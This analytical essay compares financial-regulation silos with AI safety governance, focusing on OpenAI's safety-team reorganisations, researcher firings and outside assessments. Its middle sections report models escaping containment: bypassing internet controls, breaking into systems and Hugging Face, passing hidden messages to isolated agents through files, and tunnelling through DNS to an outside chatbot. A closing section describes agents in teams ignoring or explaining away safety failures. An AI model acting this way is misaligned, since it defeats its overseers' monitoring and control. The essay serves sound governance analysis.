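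The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) had made a similar proposal a year earlier, arguing that supervisors must build AI into their core work. It also suggested using federated learning to get round the barriers to sharing data. In this method, several organisations train a model together while each keeps its own records.

Sharing information would not solve every problem Tett describes. Agustín Carstens, the former head of the Bank for International Settlements, told the meeting that most of the financial threats from AI lie outside central banks' authority. For example, banks depend heavily on a few cloud-computing companies, which a central bank may have no right to inspect even if it knows all about that dependence. The Bank of England has promised to supervise these companies as "critical third parties", which would give it authority over them as well as information about them.

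### How far the comparison with bankers holds

The technology industry resembles finance in some ways. Both put specialists who use their own jargon in charge of something that millions of other people depend on. Before 2008, British regulators divided oversight of the financial system between them and missed what fell between their areas of responsibility. Cloud companies now fall into a similar gap.

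The clearest difference is that AI fills the news, which credit derivatives never did before the crisis. Tett wrote her September column during a meeting of the UN General Assembly where many people were discussing AI's dangers, and Bill Gates had told her that AI was by far the most dangerous technology ever invented. If there is a social silence about AI, it is narrower. Tett suggests it surrounds the unglamorous work of regulators, which gets far less coverage than the warnings do.

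Bankers and AI executives also differ in what they believe about the risks. The Swiss inquiry concluded that traders at UBS sincerely thought their securities were safe, whereas the heads of AI companies say in public that their products could be catastrophic and keep building them. Because these executives have noticed the danger, blindness explains their behavior less well than it explained the bankers'.

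It is also unclear whether anyone could assemble the missing knowledge about an advanced AI model. A clerk with the right records could have added up UBS's total exposure, but even a model's developers can't fully explain why it behaves as it does. Tett partly acknowledges this when she reports that leading regulators are quietly giving less weight to explainability, the demand that people be able to understand how a model works. They are turning to monitoring what models produce, emergency off-switches and clear legal liability. Those measures make sense if some of the relevant facts are unknown to everyone, a situation for which The Silo Effect has no remedy.

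Tett has given examples that complicate the charge that the builders are a closed group. In the Newnham lecture she said that Microsoft had become the world's second-largest employer of anthropologists. She also praised Beth Goldberg of Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online misinformation by talking to different groups about how they use technology. So at least two large companies already employ the kind of people she says the industry lacks. Employing them does not guarantee that they have influence. Instagram's researchers learned a good deal about teenagers, but the executives who saw their findings were free to do little about them.

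In the 2016 discussion, boyd, who worked at Microsoft, talked about Tay, a chatbot the company withdrew that year after it began to post praise of Hitler. She said that its designers had meant it to challenge people on hostile internet forums, and that those people set out to corrupt it. By her account, the designers knew these groups existed but misjudged how the groups would behave. It is plausible that someone who had spent time on the forums would have warned them. The case does not show whether anyone at Microsoft had that knowledge or whether the designers asked.

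boyd mentioned a further obstacle. Diverse teams do better than homogeneous ones, she said, but their members believe they are doing worse and are less happy. If so, a company that goes by how well its teams think they work together will tend to drift back towards people who are alike.

### The insularity of AI safety research

Other writers have made a similar complaint about AI safety researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, who share funders, friends and often homes. They publish much of their work on their own online forums, without formal peer review. One foundation, Coefficient Giving, which the article discloses is Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024.

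The article concludes that a "small, homogeneous community" is doing much of society's preparation for advanced AI. Newnham College used almost the same phrase to describe Tett's view of the people building AI. The fear is that such a community will fall into groupthink. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which AI systems appear to deceive people in pursuit of their own goals, with experiments 50 years ago in which scientists tried to teach apes language and saw what they hoped to see. Specialists in language processing complain more mildly that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the academic field.

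Some of this separation has good reasons. University scientists long dismissed the subject as fringe, so its early researchers had few places to go. Academic review is slow, and tired reviewers increasingly hand the job to a chatbot. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that three months in this field is "like three years in the rest of the world". A close network also lets researchers exchange results quickly, which is what breaking down silos is supposed to achieve, but little reaches them from outside. When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, one answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

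The worst problem in the article is company control over what researchers publish, which has little to do with insularity. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed research papers before publication, mostly for how they would look. A former researcher there said the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its drawbacks. Outside reviewers could catch mistakes in published papers, but they could do nothing about projects that researchers never start because they expect the company to block publication.

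## OpenAI's safety teams: separate or embedded

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three safety teams that had their own leadership and moved their staff elsewhere. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported a fourth closure, which OpenAI denies. Every AI developer has to choose whether to place safety staff inside the research or product teams whose work they check (embedded safety work) or keep a separate safety team with its own leadership. Tett's argument appears to favour embedding, but the break-up of Facebook's civic integrity team suggests that embedding can weaken the specialists' position.

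### What happened to each team

By December 2023 OpenAI had divided its safety work among three groups. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), Safety Systems handled the safe release of models, Superalignment worked on AI more intelligent than people, and Preparedness assessed the safety of the company's main models. Preparedness had a written policy, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* describes as a process for tracking, forecasting and reducing catastrophic risks. The policy also created a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company.

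| When | Team | Task | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Find ways to control AI more intelligent than people | Other research groups |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people | Economists to the chief economist, the rest to various teams |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment (seven people) | Keep AI "safe, trustworthy" and in line with human values | Members reassigned; the leader became "chief futurist" |
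| July 2026 | Safety leadership | Direct the safety teams | One executive over both safety and research |
| End of July 2026, as reported in August | Preparedness | Assess catastrophic risks and design ways to contain them | Senior staff in existing teams, divided by subject |

The Superalignment team had a separate structure and prominent leaders, but it still didn't get what it needed. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. When Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that it had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its research to help the company meet its safety goals.

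Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, announced his departure and the team's closure together. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he wanted to be more independent. Mission Alignment closed more quietly, and OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that its members had moved to other roles (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also described one executive in charge of both.

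The dispute over Preparedness is partly about the word "disbanded". TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the Financial Times report and added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times, which did not withdraw its report, had also said that senior staff divided the work by subject. The two accounts largely agree on who does the work but disagree on whether those people still form a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to a narrower job on the implications of self-improving AI.

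### The case for each arrangement

OpenAI's 2024 explanation for closing its Superalignment team is an argument for embedding safety staff in other teams. TNW, though mostly critical of the company, gives a fuller version of the argument. A central risk team can turn into a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, and the people who write its assessments aren't the ones closest to the models. A biological risk specialist who works beside the engineers who train a model can ask for a change before training starts. Many security organisations have moved towards embedding their experts and regarded it as an improvement.

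Leike is the best-known defender of separate safety teams. He told the Financial Times in 2026 that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products", much as he had written on leaving. An embedded specialist may report to a manager whose success depends on releasing the model. A team with its own head can bring an unwelcome finding to senior executives without asking that manager first. TNW adds that outsiders and staff could hold a named team accountable for its judgement afterwards. Safety specialists might also have needed some protection at the time, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

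Tett's cases don't conclusively favour embedding. At UBS, several groups each understood part of the danger, but nobody added up the total. Dividing work on catastrophic risk by subject could recreate that problem, since a model that is good at hacking might also be able to improve itself. Having every subject leader report to Jain is a sensible precaution, provided she has time to combine their findings and enough authority to act on them.

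The Safety Advisory Group also looks across subjects. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A separate body with this remit can make sure that leaders know about a risk, but it can't make them accept its advice.

### The breakout of July 2026

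OpenAI's worst known safety failure happened before the reported break-up of Preparedness. In early July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI Publishes Safety Measures for AI in Development in Three Stages* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises OpenAI's findings. The models left files on an internal service for fetching software packages, as messages to other agents OpenAI had meant to isolate them from, and used the same service to reach the internet.

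OpenAI had a separate Preparedness team at the time of the breakout, so having one was not enough to prevent it. The team's reported break-up at the end of July came too late to have caused the breakout.

OpenAI had apparently been warned beforehand that its way of training models might end in a "breakaway hacking incident", according to a Financial Times report quoted by The Stack. In earlier tests, models had shown they could escape their environments. If the warning reached executives who could have changed the training and didn't, the case resembles UBS, where the treasury's proposal for a cap was rejected. If it stopped with the people who ran the earlier tests, the failure fits Tett's theory much better. The quoted passage doesn't make clear which happened.

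OpenAI has described a mistake that looks more like a mental silo. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on models in use by staff and on large training runs, which it "considered the highest-risk workloads". It had not applied the same monitoring to every other run in which a model could use tools. A hacking test is neither staff use nor a large training run. UBS's senior managers made a similar error with the assets they had classified as safe.

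### Pauses and reviews

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

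OpenAI's defenders can fairly point out that all this happened after the reorganisation. The company had also found, on 7 August, that a forthcoming model named Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own policy. It tightened the controls on Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating, the first of its kind. At this level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. So the company could still reach a conclusion about its own product that was against its commercial interest.

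The pause is weaker evidence that embedded staff can win an argument. TNW notes that OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision, and by then regulators and members of Congress were asking about the breakout. Safety staff had a much easier case to make in August than whoever gave the earlier warning. A harder test would be a finding that only OpenAI knew about and that would delay a profitable release.

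The August rules did connect groups in a way Tett would recognise as silo-busting. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The three groups therefore have the same information and a procedure to follow if they remain uncertain, which UBS's risk committee never had.

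A month later, on 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes part of the trouble to a failed kill switch. People knew of the problem and, as far as anyone has reported, wanted to stop it. They lacked a working way to do so, and changing who reported to whom would not have provided one.

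OpenAI set out its revised approach on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now goes through three stages: research, use by staff, and release to customers. It must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage. In the research stage, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. A central control system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers didn't include a stop function in their programs.

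This central switch partly makes up for having no separate team, since a halt no longer depends on each research group's code. The disclosure rules also help, because any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. An embedded specialist therefore has a way around a reluctant manager, at least on publication.

The reviews draw on the idea of a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk of an activity is acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". Writing one would force different specialists to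 combine what they know in a single document, which would help with the UBS problem. But the result would still depend on who judges the argument and what happens to anyone who says it isn't good enough.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Within days of that publication, OpenAI had fired Jasmine Wang, who co-led its safety-case programme, and by 2 October it had also fired Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face breakout.

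OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings were "not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave few further details. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, Korbak says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job.

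Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the company was developing its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account that she had been given access to for recruiting. She said she had asked IT to remove the access, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

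The two sides disagree most sharply about whether the rules were clear. If they were, OpenAI may just have been enforcing confidentiality, and the firings are weak evidence of its attitude to safety. If OpenAI was writing the rules during the investigation, it punished people for guessing wrong about work it had asked them to do. OpenAI has published too little for an outsider to decide between these accounts.

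The letter's warning about the effect on colleagues doesn't depend entirely on who was right. Staff who can't tell what is allowed will probably speak less to outsiders, and perhaps to each other. The three had been insider-outsiders in Tett's sense, with technical knowledge of the company and regular contact with independent researchers. Such people are easy to suspect of disloyalty. Many others at OpenAI also had safety concerns. According to the letter, 394 employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, whose title used Wang's term for controlling the speed of development.

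Secrecy at an AI company can also be a deliberate security measure. Details of how a model escaped could help an attacker, and a rival or hostile government would like the model itself. The July breakout became possible partly because agents that OpenAI meant to isolate shared a service. A rule that keeps information within a small group isn't necessarily a silo that managers should remove, but it becomes a problem when it keeps the information from people responsible for checking the work.

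### Outside assessors and other companies

OpenAI's arrangement for outside assessors shows how hard this is to get right. In September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot. The dismissed researchers had feared that the company would use their firing to end its work with METR or to restrict auditors. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, but there is some support for the fear about restricting auditors.

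NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Under the terms Apollo described, its assessors must inform OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with employees who contact them without prior approval. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. She said conversations with staff matter because "they help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

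An employee who remembers the October firings might hesitate to approach an assessor under those terms. But the assessors work for organisations that OpenAI can't reorganise, an advantage no internal safety team has.

Anthropic has combined safety authority with research leadership. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gave a designated officer a role in approving decisions to train and release models, and the company appointed its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, to the post. In a research summary that August, Google DeepMind described a safety and alignment organisation in which one group studied the dangers of future AI and another worked on the safety of its Gemini models. On paper, Anthropic's arrangement was closer to OpenAI's later merger of safety and research, while Google DeepMind kept a distinct safety organisation with some of its staff working on Gemini.

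### An experiment with teams of AI agents

Srinivasan and Matthews (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested a related problem on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with some independence. They compared single agents with teams on ten tasks that involved writing consulting proposals and on two software projects, one for deciding which possible sepsis patients need attention first and one for recommending news. Teams could behave less safely than an agent working alone, and this gap did not clearly shrink with more capable models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another.

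Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to look for safety failures in the whole system. When a problem appeared, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Letting them talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work did not reliably help. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system did restore the behaviour of a single agent, as did having a coordinating agent publish a document of safety requirements.

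This finding is directly useful to AI companies because they run teams of agents themselves. OpenAI, for example, has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. The finding also supports a more limited version of Tett's argument, that communication helps if somebody is responsible for acting on what the group learns. For the same reason, it gives some support to TNW's concern about dividing Preparedness by subject, although OpenAI does have a head of safety.

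The result is only suggestive for human organisations. The agents had no salaries or careers to protect and no shares that would lose value if a release slipped. The agent in charge of safety didn't have to fear dismissal, and no executive with a sales target could overrule it. People also remember how colleagues fared after raising a concern, while an agent can start each project with no such memories. The experiment deals with responsibilities that nobody has taken up, whereas critics of OpenAI such as Leike complain that people there did take them up but couldn't get the resources or decisions they needed.
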